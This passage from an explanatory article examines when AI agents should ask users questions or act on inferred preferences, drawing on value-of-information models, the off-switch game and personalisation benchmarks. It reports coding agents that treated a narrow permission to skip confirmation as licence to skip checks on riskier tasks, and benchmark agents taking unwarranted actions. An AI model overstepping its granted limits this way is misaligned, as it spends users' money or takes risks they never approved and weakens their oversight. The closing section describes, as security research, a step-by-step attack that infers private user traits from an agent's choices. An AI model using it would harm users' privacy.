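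Dong and colleagues show the same effect in a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In one animal game, the agent that calculated the value of information stopped after eight questions at 55 per cent confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. With a 90 per cent threshold, it would have needed 17 questions to reach that answer. In one diagnosis, the threshold rule would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome, while the agent that calculated the value of information kept asking and changed its diagnosis.

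### Calculating the value with a language model

The Boston agent has three values of w and a formula for how he chooses. A language model with a real request has neither, so it must estimate everything in the calculation. In the flight test by Dong and colleagues, the agent sees five earlier choices by a simulated user and has to pick one of three new flights. It works in five steps:

1. The language model reads the choices and gives probabilities for each feature, such as a 60 per cent chance that the user wants a lower price.
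2. It considers a few multiple-choice questions, each about one feature.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is, then estimates the user's preferences again as if it had received that answer.
4. A program calculates how much the answers would improve the choice of flight on average, and subtracts the cost of the question.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process. When no question has a positive net value, it picks a flight.

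The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The reward measures how well the chosen flight matches the user's hidden preferences, and the last two columns show the reward minus a penalty for asking questions.

| Rule | Questions | Reward | Net, at 0.01 per question | Net, at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
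| Ask until 90% confident | 2.8 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Value of information, told that a question costs 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Value of information, told that a question costs 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The agent did as well with one or two well-chosen questions as with four fixed ones. It also beat the threshold rule while asking fewer questions, so much of its advantage came from choosing better questions as well as stopping at the right time.

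The last two rows show that when questions cost 0.05, the agent did better if it treated them as costing 0.01. It must have undervalued its questions, which can happen if a model is too sure of its first estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model tested, did not have this problem.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all their tasks, even though they had tuned only the alternatives for each condition. The two clear losses came in the guessing game with Gemini, when the penalty for asking questions was high. At a penalty of 0.10, the method scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a 50 per cent confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the zero the agent would have scored by asking nothing. The detailed results also include a few narrow losses, such as 0.52 against 0.54 for asking nothing in an online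 shop, so the count of 18 seems to include near misses as matches.

The method depends on calibration, because an overconfident model will undervalue asking. Dong and colleagues judged the models reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases. They also plotted a calibration curve for flights but drew no conclusion from it. The method's good results with poorly calibrated probabilities are encouraging, but its losses when questions carry a high penalty show that it doesn't reliably identify when a question is no longer worth asking.

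Looking only one question ahead causes a different error, in which the agent skips questions that are useful only together. Suppose an early flight would be worth $100 more to the traveller if his meeting goes ahead and his colleague is coming, but would leave him $120 worse off otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50 per cent chance. If the agent learns only that the meeting is on, the early flight still loses him $10 on average, so the agent wouldn't change the booking. Learning only that the colleague is coming gives the same result. An agent that values each question separately therefore asks neither, although knowing both answers is worth $25 on average.

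### Agents that expect corrections

REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, accounts for possible corrections when deciding whether to ask or act. A language model lists possible meanings of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a question and the user's corrections to an action. The agent asks or acts depending on which has the higher expected reward after penalties.

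They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions, with a language model playing the user. In one setup the agent's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. The table compares three agents built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two had the same limits on how many words the user would read and write without penalty.

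| Agent | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when the user can correct | Corrections | Answer quality with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Asks to reduce uncertainty | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Decides for itself, with a standard prompt | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |

Only REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections became possible. Its answers were hardly better than those of the agent with a standard prompt, so its benefit here was saving the user effort.

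More reasoning does not necessarily help a model judge when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard agent prompt and varied its reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to their first interpretation of the request. A booking agent, for example, might compare forty flights in detail without considering whether the traveller would mind a stop.

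Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film instead of asking which one the user meant. Such answers scored higher than those of every agent that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An agent that only recommends flights can likewise show a direct flight and a one-stop with their prices, but an agent that buys the ticket has to choose one.

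Corrections from real people may be less dependable than those in the test. When nine people judged whether the answers would have satisfied them, they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the disputed cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning of the question. People will not correct errors they miss, so an agent that relies on corrections should expect some of its errors to go uncorrected.

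In a second test, the agent planned cooking tasks for a simulated user who had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and could not correct the agent. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked, so getting more answers does not guarantee a better plan.

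### Answers that help with later tasks

At $145 extra, asking the Boston traveller about direct flights was worth only $2 for that trip. But the answer would also help with later bookings at $60 or $90 extra, where it is worth much more. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, propose counting this later benefit:

value of asking = expected gain over future tasks − cost of asking

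In one example, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and each flight booking that uses the answer improves by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking calculates a net loss of 0.10 every time, so it never asks, even on the hundredth flight. Three uses exactly offset the penalty, and a fourth brings a net gain of 0.05.

This calculation assumes that the answer stays true. If the preference has a one-in-five chance of changing permanently before each later flight, the agent must use the answer five times for the question to be worth asking. If the chance is one in three, the expected gain does not exceed 0.15, however often the user flies.

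Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 180 simulated users with ten tasks each, such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings. Each user had 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start. Net utility is the quality of the agent's choices minus the user's effort in answering questions and the risk of disclosing personal information.

| Rule | Questions per user | Quality of choices | Net utility |
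|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model thinks most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Ask if it helps the current task enough | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Ask if it helps later tasks enough | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Program that knows the hidden answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking everything led to better choices but a lower net utility than asking nothing. This result depends on how much the researchers deducted for effort and disclosure. At 40 per cent of those deductions, asking everything would have had a slightly higher net utility than asking nothing. The language model was poor at judging what was worth knowing, as it asked about every attribute that had no effect on any task, such as a favourite colour.

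Counting later tasks gave an advantage of only 0.091 across ten tasks, which could be due to chance. Across twenty tasks, the advantage was 0.263 among the 120 users who had at least one preference that was worth asking about only because it would be used repeatedly. The agent that valued only the current task asked about 5 per cent of these preferences, while the agent that counted later tasks asked about 80 per cent. The program given the future tasks in advance asked about 45 per cent, so the agent that counts later tasks still asks too much.

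That program also never asked about such a preference before the first task that used it. An agent can therefore wait to ask about seats until the traveller books a flight, provided it then counts the later flights too. These results come from one small language model and invented users who never tired of questions or answered vaguely, and real frequent flyers may be less patient.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

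REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this game, a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows, so the agent has to learn it from what the person says and does. By contrast, an agent with a fixed goal of buying the cheapest ticket has no reason to consider the traveller's objections, because they can only hinder that goal.

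In the Boston example, when the direct flight costs $90 extra, an agent in an assistance game can book the one-stop, buy the direct flight, or propose the direct flight and let the traveller decide. Compared with booking the one-stop, buying the direct flight loses him $7 on average. Proposing it gains him $25 on average, before subtracting the inconvenience of asking, because he will accept only if the direct flight is worth the extra money to him. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good does better by leaving the decision to the person, if the person judges well.

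Overconfidence removes this reason to defer. Suppose two agents have seen only the traveller's first booking, when he paid $80 extra to fly direct. The first sets the noise scale s at $40 and assigns a 66 per cent probability to w being $150. The second sets s at $10 and assigns 95 per cent. If the next direct flight costs $90 extra, both would buy it, but a question is worth $18 to the first agent and less than $2 to the second. If a question costs $5, only the first will ask.

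An agent can also be overconfident because it has left out a possible explanation for the user's behaviour. If it doesn't consider that an employer's travel policy might explain a choice, it assigns no value to asking who paid. A better decision rule can't fix this, because the rule compares only the explanations the agent has considered.

The argument for deferring also weakens as the agent learns. After fifty consistent bookings, it may know w so well that no answer could change its choice, which reduces the value of information to zero. If the only reason to ask were to get information, the agent should then stop asking permanently.

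### Prediction and permission

A traveller can also use his answer to give the agent permission to spend his money. Suppose the agent reads in his email that his sister is getting married in Denver, and predicts with 99 per cent confidence that he will want a $400 flight. Asking would give it almost no new information, but if it buys the ticket without asking, it has spent $400 on something he never requested, and he may object even though the prediction was right.

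The legal scholar Cass Sunstein surveyed people about predictive shopping, in which a seller uses their past purchases to buy things for them before they order (*Choosing Not to Choose*, 2015). People were more willing to accept it for household staples than for books, and they preferred signing up themselves to being enrolled automatically. The value of information can explain the first result, since the need for soap is easier to predict than taste in books and a mistake matters less, but it can't explain the second, because the seller's predictions are equally good however the customer joins.

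In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose among an assistant's replies in 500 dialogues across five languages. When the user had clearly stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4 per cent of the time. When the evidence was uncertain, they did so only 8.5 per cent of the time. Most of their other choices were replies that asked for information, checked the old preference or offered several options.

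So people do want an assistant to act unasked on what they have told it. But an estimate of w from two bookings counts as an uncertain preference, even if the agent assigns it a high probability. The study also didn't involve purchases, where people might want more checks.

The eight language models that Dey and colleagues tested mostly acted on the old preference even when it was uncertain. They picked a suitable reply from four options 82 per cent of the time, but wrote one themselves only 37 per cent of the time. When told which approach to take, they followed it in 95 per cent of replies. This supports having a separate step choose the approach, as REVOIR does, and the language model write the reply.

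There are good reasons to let an agent act without asking more often than a cautious designer might like. The traveller delegated the booking to save himself effort, and fares can rise while the agent waits for his answer. A badly framed question can lead him to state a preference he doesn't have. Each answer also gives the agent more personal information, a concern that both Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues raise. If 98 out of a hundred requests deserve approval, he may stop reading them and approve the two he should refuse.

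The case for acting is strongest when the user has requested the purchase and can easily undo it. The agent could book a refundable one-stop flight and write, "The direct flight is $90 more, and you can switch for free until tomorrow." The user can ignore the message if he is happy with the booking, or use the information to change it if he isn't.

OpenAI takes a similar position in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company wants models to understand what users intend and value instead of only following instructions literally, but says current models don't yet fully do so. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user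 mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model may not treat its prediction of what a user would decide as the user's decision. The blogger thezvi quotes this rule in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, along with an example. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and the model can see an old order confirmation from another restaurant where the user noted a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking. Even if the model is nearly certain that the user wants no peanuts, it still needs permission, because adding the note would disclose the user's health information to a new restaurant.

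A user can also give permission once for many decisions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an OpenAI example in which a model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours before arranging a business trip to London. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user better. The Boston traveller could similarly let his agent buy any refundable flight under $400 and pay up to $100 extra to avoid a stop. Such limits need precise wording, since coding agents that were allowed to skip confirmation on a small chore have treated this as permission to skip checks on far riskier tasks. Limits also can't cover everything. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details.

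## How often agents act correctly on inferred preferences

A rule for when to ask helps only if the agent notices that a detail is missing. Ning and colleagues tested this with iPrefBench, which they published in October 2026. It runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that hold the data of one fictional user, Jordan Avery. The agent starts each task with a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, messages and restaurant bookings.

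The 130 tasks are short requests that leave details open. An average task has about two details that the agent can infer from the log and about one that only the user can supply. If the log's evidence for a habit was weak or mixed, human reviewers strengthened it. For details that only the user could supply, they chose answers that differed from the apps' default values where possible. The agent could ask questions of a language model playing Jordan, which answered only what it was asked. A task counted as fully right only if the agent completed every operation and got every detail right.

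| Model | Operations completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details it asked about | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
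| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 26.2% |

Operating the apps was easier for the agents than working out what the user wanted. Even with the whole log in its prompt and clear habits to find, Opus 5 got nearly one in four inferable details wrong. It sent only 46 questions, although 76 tasks needed at least one, and about a third of what it asked for was unnecessary. An AI judge rated the wording of the agents' questions almost perfect, so their difficulty was in recognising when to ask.

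Agents also correctly guessed some details that they could learn only by asking. Kimi K3 asked about 16 per cent of these details and got 39 per cent of all of them right. If it chose correctly whenever it asked, just over a quarter of its guesses about the rest were correct. Users can't tell a lucky guess from a sound inference, so a few good bookings don't show that an agent knows when to ask.

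### Silent guesses and silent defaults

Ning and colleagues examined all 175 tasks that Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B failed. Of these failures, 89 per cent of Sonnet's and 84 per cent of Qwen's included at least one of four errors:

| | The agent never noticed the choice | The agent noticed it and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user knows the answer | Silent default | Silent guess |
| The log shows the answer | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

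In one silent default, the agent accepted the dates already on the flight app's form without treating them as a choice, when Jordan wanted a round trip for "a few days coming up". In a silent guess, the agent ordered a car for a ride "with friends" and assumed a group of at most four. There were five people, so one had no seat.

The log contained enough information to avoid the other two kinds of error. An agent booking a Japanese restaurant missed that Jordan always chooses a seat type and usually picks the bar at Japanese restaurants. Another agent started recording a run as the "usual morning workout", although Jordan had switched to cycling in the past month.

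A confidence threshold or a value-of-information rule can catch a silent guess, because the agent has considered the question. Qwen often considered asking in its reasoning, then found reasons to guess instead. These rules don't work for a silent default, since the agent assigns no probabilities to a choice it hasn't noticed. A booking agent could reduce this risk by checking every field on the form before it pays and noting whether the value came from the request, the history, the user or the app. Any value that came only from the app would then need a decision.

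### When the history points the wrong way

In 34 of the tasks, following the old habit would lead to a mistake. Jordan's request contradicted the habit in 11 of them, and recent behaviour had moved away from it in 10. In both groups, agents got fewer personal details right than in the benchmark as a whole, but completed the operations about as well.

In the other 13, the preferred option was unavailable. Agents then asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent got more of the details that could be learned only by asking right. An agent can easily tell from an empty search result that something is wrong, but it has to compare recent events with older ones to notice a change of habit. The groups are small, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

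Some agents handled even an obvious obstacle badly. When Jordan asked for the ribeye steak from an earlier Costco order and the shop had none, one agent ran ten different searches for it. Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another shop, which the agent could have learned only by asking.

### What more questions achieve

Ning and colleagues then added a phase before each task, where the agent had to list what it could not determine from the log and ask about it.

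| Model | Clarification phase | Ask-only details it asked about | Requests that were necessary | Ask-only details right | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 25.7% | 60.4% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 85.0% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 21.2% | 70.6% | 29.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 69.0% | 60.9% | 65.0% | 35.4% |

With this phase, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 did without it. But Sonnet also made about one unnecessary request per task, up from one in every seven tasks. For each additional task it got fully right, it made about six more unnecessary requests and three or four more useful ones. If each request takes the user half a minute, that is about five minutes per additional success. This is worthwhile for a non-refundable flight, but someone ordering lunch might prefer to do it themselves.

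Users also differ in how often they want to be asked questions. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with different preferences, such as for pace and how often an agent should ask for confirmation. When agents took these preferences into account, AI judges rated the interaction 7.6 per cent higher on average. An agent could therefore learn from past conversations how often to ask.

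A longer history did not make agents better at asking. Qwen3.8-27B got 35 per cent of inferable details right with no history and 63 per cent with the 50 most relevant events, and the full log brought no further improvement. Its score on details it could learn only by asking barely changed, while the share of these it asked about fell from 34 to 21 per cent.

The log contains many past party sizes, so a guess at tomorrow's probably seems reasonable. In the London example, the agent would see from earlier trips how long the traveller usually stays, and it might fill in a return date instead of asking for one.

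### How errors add up

Opus 5 got 69 per cent of all personal details right, and the average task had nearly three. If every task had three details and Opus 5 had an independent 69 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all three right in 33 per cent of tasks (0.69³). To succeed, it would also have to complete the operations. The measured success rate was higher, at 47.7 per cent, because the details and the errors are spread unevenly across tasks.

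If a third of the tasks have one personal detail, a third have three and a third have five, the agent would get everything right in 69, 33 and 16 per cent of them respectively, or 39 per cent overall. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If all tasks have three details, and the agent gets each detail right 95 per cent of the time in half of the tasks and 43 per cent in the other half, its accuracy per detail is still 69 per cent. But it gets all three right in 86 per cent of the easy tasks and 8 per cent of the hard ones, or 47 per cent overall. These divisions are invented, but they show how an agent can complete more tasks without any errors when its errors are concentrated in certain tasks.

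A whole trip involves more preferences than most phone tasks. *ACCORD* (2026) tested agents on 100 trips, each with two to four bookings and about eleven preferences. The agents had no history of the user's behaviour, so they had to learn the preferences in conversation with a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, scored 81 per cent for meeting preferences, counting partial credit, but met all of them in only 21 per cent of trips. If an agent had an independent 81 per cent chance of meeting each of eleven preferences, it would meet all of them in about 10 per cent of trips.

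The simulated travellers' preferences were of four kinds, and Sonnet's score depended on the kind:

| Kind of preference | Score |
|---|---|
| Firm, but left out of the request | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 |
| Impossible at first, so the agent had to negotiate a fallback | 0.61 |
| Formed only when the agent mentioned a relevant feature | 0.65 |

An agent can't learn a preference of the last kind by asking about it directly, because the traveller doesn't have it yet. In the shopping version of the test, Sonnet scored only 0.23 on these preferences. A prompt that made it decide at every step whether to raise an uncertainty increased its messages per trip from 4.5 to 7.5, but the share of trips that met every preference fell from 21 to 19 per cent.

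### Agents that cannot ask

*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested how much web agents can learn from recorded behaviour alone. Each of ten fictional users had twelve preferences, such as cycling instead of driving, and twelve recorded browsing sessions, each showing one preference. The 480 tasks took place on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. For each task, a program retrieved the two sessions that seemed most relevant. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote down the preference they showed, and a larger model then carried out the task.

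| What Gemini 3 Pro had to go on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 7.7% |
| Sessions from a user with opposing preferences | 7.5% |
| Sessions from the right user | 15.6% |
| All of the user's true preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the true preference the task needed | 82.9% |

Giving the agent the right user's history added 8 points, while giving it the true preference would have added 75. Two people who watched 60 of the recordings identified the preference 86 per cent of the time on average, so the evidence was available. Retrieval found the right session in 72 per cent of cases, but Gemini's behaviour matched the preference in only 28 per cent of tasks, so most of the loss came after retrieval. One common error was mistaking a habit of filtering products for a habit of sorting them.

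The 15.6 per cent figure is partly due to the design, which relied on a small model to interpret screenshots, so a stronger system might do much better with the same histories. But even when Gemini acted on the right preference, it completed the task only 47 per cent of the time. Its errors included clicking the wrong things and failing to stop at the right time.

Tasks with two preferences were much harder than those with one. Gemini's success rate fell from 22.9 to 8.3 per cent, though it would have fallen to 5.3 per cent if its chances of satisfying each preference had been independent. *PersonaTrail* (2026), which recorded user histories on real websites, also found that existing web agents with memory struggled because they discarded latent preferences and details of past sessions.

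### Agents with a history and a user to ask

Two other tests give agents both a user's history and someone to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences that change over time, and its tasks cover delivery, local services and travel. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing model, succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts when it had the full history.

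Each model tried every task four times. Opus succeeded all four times in 34 per cent of tasks, compared with the 6 per cent expected if every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success. It succeeded at least once in 66 per cent. So it got about a third of the tasks right every time, a third wrong every time, and the remaining third right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Agents did worse when they had to notice that information was missing. Claude models averaged 46 per cent on ordinary personalised tasks and 27 per cent on tasks that required this. Giving Claude the true preferences raised its score only to 51 per cent. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user, which suggests that many errors came from failing to use preferences as well as from failing to infer them.

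*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated Android phone. With full instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94 per cent of easy tasks and 71 per cent of hard ones, but it completed 44 per cent of 86 personalised tasks with vague instructions. The researchers attributed two thirds of the failures on personalised tasks to too little clarification and 2 per cent to a wrongly identified preference.

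This makes inference seem much easier than it was in iPrefBench. But the user in the Android test could also answer questions about preferences that the log revealed, so a failure to infer a preference could look like a failure to ask about it. Asking more questions was not enough either, since another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, asked about twice as many as Claude but completed fewer tasks.

### Why the scores can't be compared

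The best scores in these tests range from 16 to 50 per cent, but they measure different things.

| Test | Evidence about the user | Can the agent ask? | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | Full activity log of one user | Yes | Every operation and detail right | 47.7% |
| AdaptArena | Two retrieved browsing sessions | No | Correct answer or final web page | 15.6% |
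| VitaBench 2.0 | Full record of conversations and behaviour | Yes | Task success, averaged over four attempts | 50.3% |
| KnowU-Bench, personalised tasks | Phone log with irrelevant entries | Yes | A score above 0.99 out of 1 | 44.2% |
| AcCoRD, travel | None | Yes | Every preference met in every booking | 21.0% |

The same model can score very differently on two of these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 42 per cent in VitaBench but met every preference in 21 per cent of AcCoRD's trips. The AcCoRD figure is lower because the trips contained many preferences, and a trip counted only if the agent met all of them.

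Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, argue against comparing such scores unless the tests match in the user profiles, the changes they introduce and the tasks they count. Comparisons within one test are more useful. In all three tests that made this comparison, agents did much better when given the user's true preferences than when they had to infer them. The improvement varied by test, and with the true preferences Gemini reached 83 per cent on the websites but Claude reached only 51 per cent in VitaBench.

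### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

A success rate of 48 per cent would be less of a problem if the agent could tell which half of its bookings were likely to be wrong. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error. Researchers sort an agent's guesses into groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with how often its guesses were right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

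Here n_b is the number of guesses in group b and N is the total. Suppose an agent makes 50 guesses with 90 per cent confidence and gets 35 right, then makes 50 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 30 right. The agent is 20 points too confident in the first group, and its confidence matches its accuracy in the second, so the average error is 10 points. This average does not show that all the overconfidence is in the guesses the agent would act on.

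There is little direct evidence on how reliable guesses about preferences are. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested two small language models on predicting whether real users would like or dislike comments in Luxembourgish. Both models were overconfident, and a simple statistical method was more accurate and better calibrated than either. The model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 3 billion but had a higher calibration error.

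Longer histories also made the models more accurate but less confident. For an overconfident model, this narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but confidence should normally rise as predictions improve. An agent that used its confidence to decide whether to ask the user might therefore ask more often as its guesses got better. Fine-tuning on the task greatly reduced the calibration error and made the models more confident in their correct predictions than in their wrong ones.

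A second study, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), suggests that a model's confidence can stay nearly constant even when its accuracy varies widely. It checked whether the items that language models recommended existed in the catalogue. In twelve test conditions, average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39 to 99 per cent. Changing the prompt lowered Claude's average confidence on one dataset from 67 to 53, though 91 per cent of the items it recommended with the new prompt existed. An item can exist without the user wanting it, but the result is still a reason not to use a stated "80 per cent" as a threshold without checking it.

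The agents' behaviour also suggests overconfidence. KnowU-Bench included 64 tasks without instructions, in which the agent had to decide from the time, the place and the user's routine whether to act, propose something or stay silent. In these tasks, 60 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were unwarranted actions, and 20 per cent were failures to act when it should have. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models on a range of tasks, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average.

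### What simulated users leave untested

Researchers designed the user's preferences in all five agent tests, and in the four that allow questions, a language model simulating the user answered the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than people and varied less. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Simulators that also rated the agent often rated it higher than people did.

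In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best agents in iPrefBench. Simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English.

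Ning's simulated user avoids one of these faults, because it is not allowed to volunteer information. People checked 89 of its answers and found 86 accurate and complete, with nothing extra. But a real traveller might misread the question, answer half of it, lose patience or not know the answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises simulations in which the user can answer any question about any feature, because they reward agents for asking a long list of questions at the start.

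The planted histories are also clearer than real ones. Ning's reviewers made sure the log supported each habit, and each recorded session in AdaptArena showed a single preference. A real booking history contains trips an employer paid for and flights chosen from a list the agent never saw. Many of the planted preferences are simple facts, such as a usual restaurant or means of transport. Estimating w is harder because the right choice changes with the price.

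Agents would not necessarily do worse with real users. Ning and colleagues chose answers that agents could learn only by asking and that differed from the default, while in ordinary life a default such as a table for two may be exactly what the user wants. Using the default without asking would then succeed more often than it did in the test, but inferences from messy histories would probably succeed less often. It is unknown which effect would be larger.

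Studies with real people have measured only parts of the problem. Ellis and Huang tested predictions of people's choices between lotteries, and Fliggy changed the order of flights in its trial but left the booking to users. Neither study let an agent spend money on an inferred preference and then asked whether the user was satisfied. Qian and colleagues recommend checking simulated profiles against logs from people who have consented to share them. A booking company could show users a sample of completed bookings with the alternatives and prices, and ask which they would have chosen.

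### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent that acts correctly on inferred preferences also gives other people evidence about them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied an attacker who deals with the agent in the ordinary way, for example as a service provider, and cannot see its memory. Their attack works roughly like this:

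1. The attacker makes a request that leaves something open, such as a restaurant recommendation with no mention of diet.
2. If the agent recommends vegetarian places, the attacker forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
3. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice was a one-off.
4. It then tries a different task, such as catering, where the same diet would lead to a similar choice.
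5. It keeps the hypothesis only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

The method recovered private information from several commercial memory services and a working personal agent without access to the stored records. Filtering the agent's replies still let much of the information through. Stronger controls reduced the leak but also made the agent less useful, because an agent that follows a user's preferences reveals them through its choices.

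An airline's sales program could use the same idea to estimate w. Suppose it offers the Boston traveller's agent a direct flight for $60 more than the one-stop, and the agent accepts. On the next trip the direct flight costs $100 more, and the agent refuses. If the agent always follows its estimate, the program can infer that the estimate is between $60 and $100, and can narrow the range with each new price. A person who sometimes chose against his preferences would reveal less. The agent can limit what it reveals by collecting offers from several airlines and comparing them privately, so that each seller learns only whether it made the sale.
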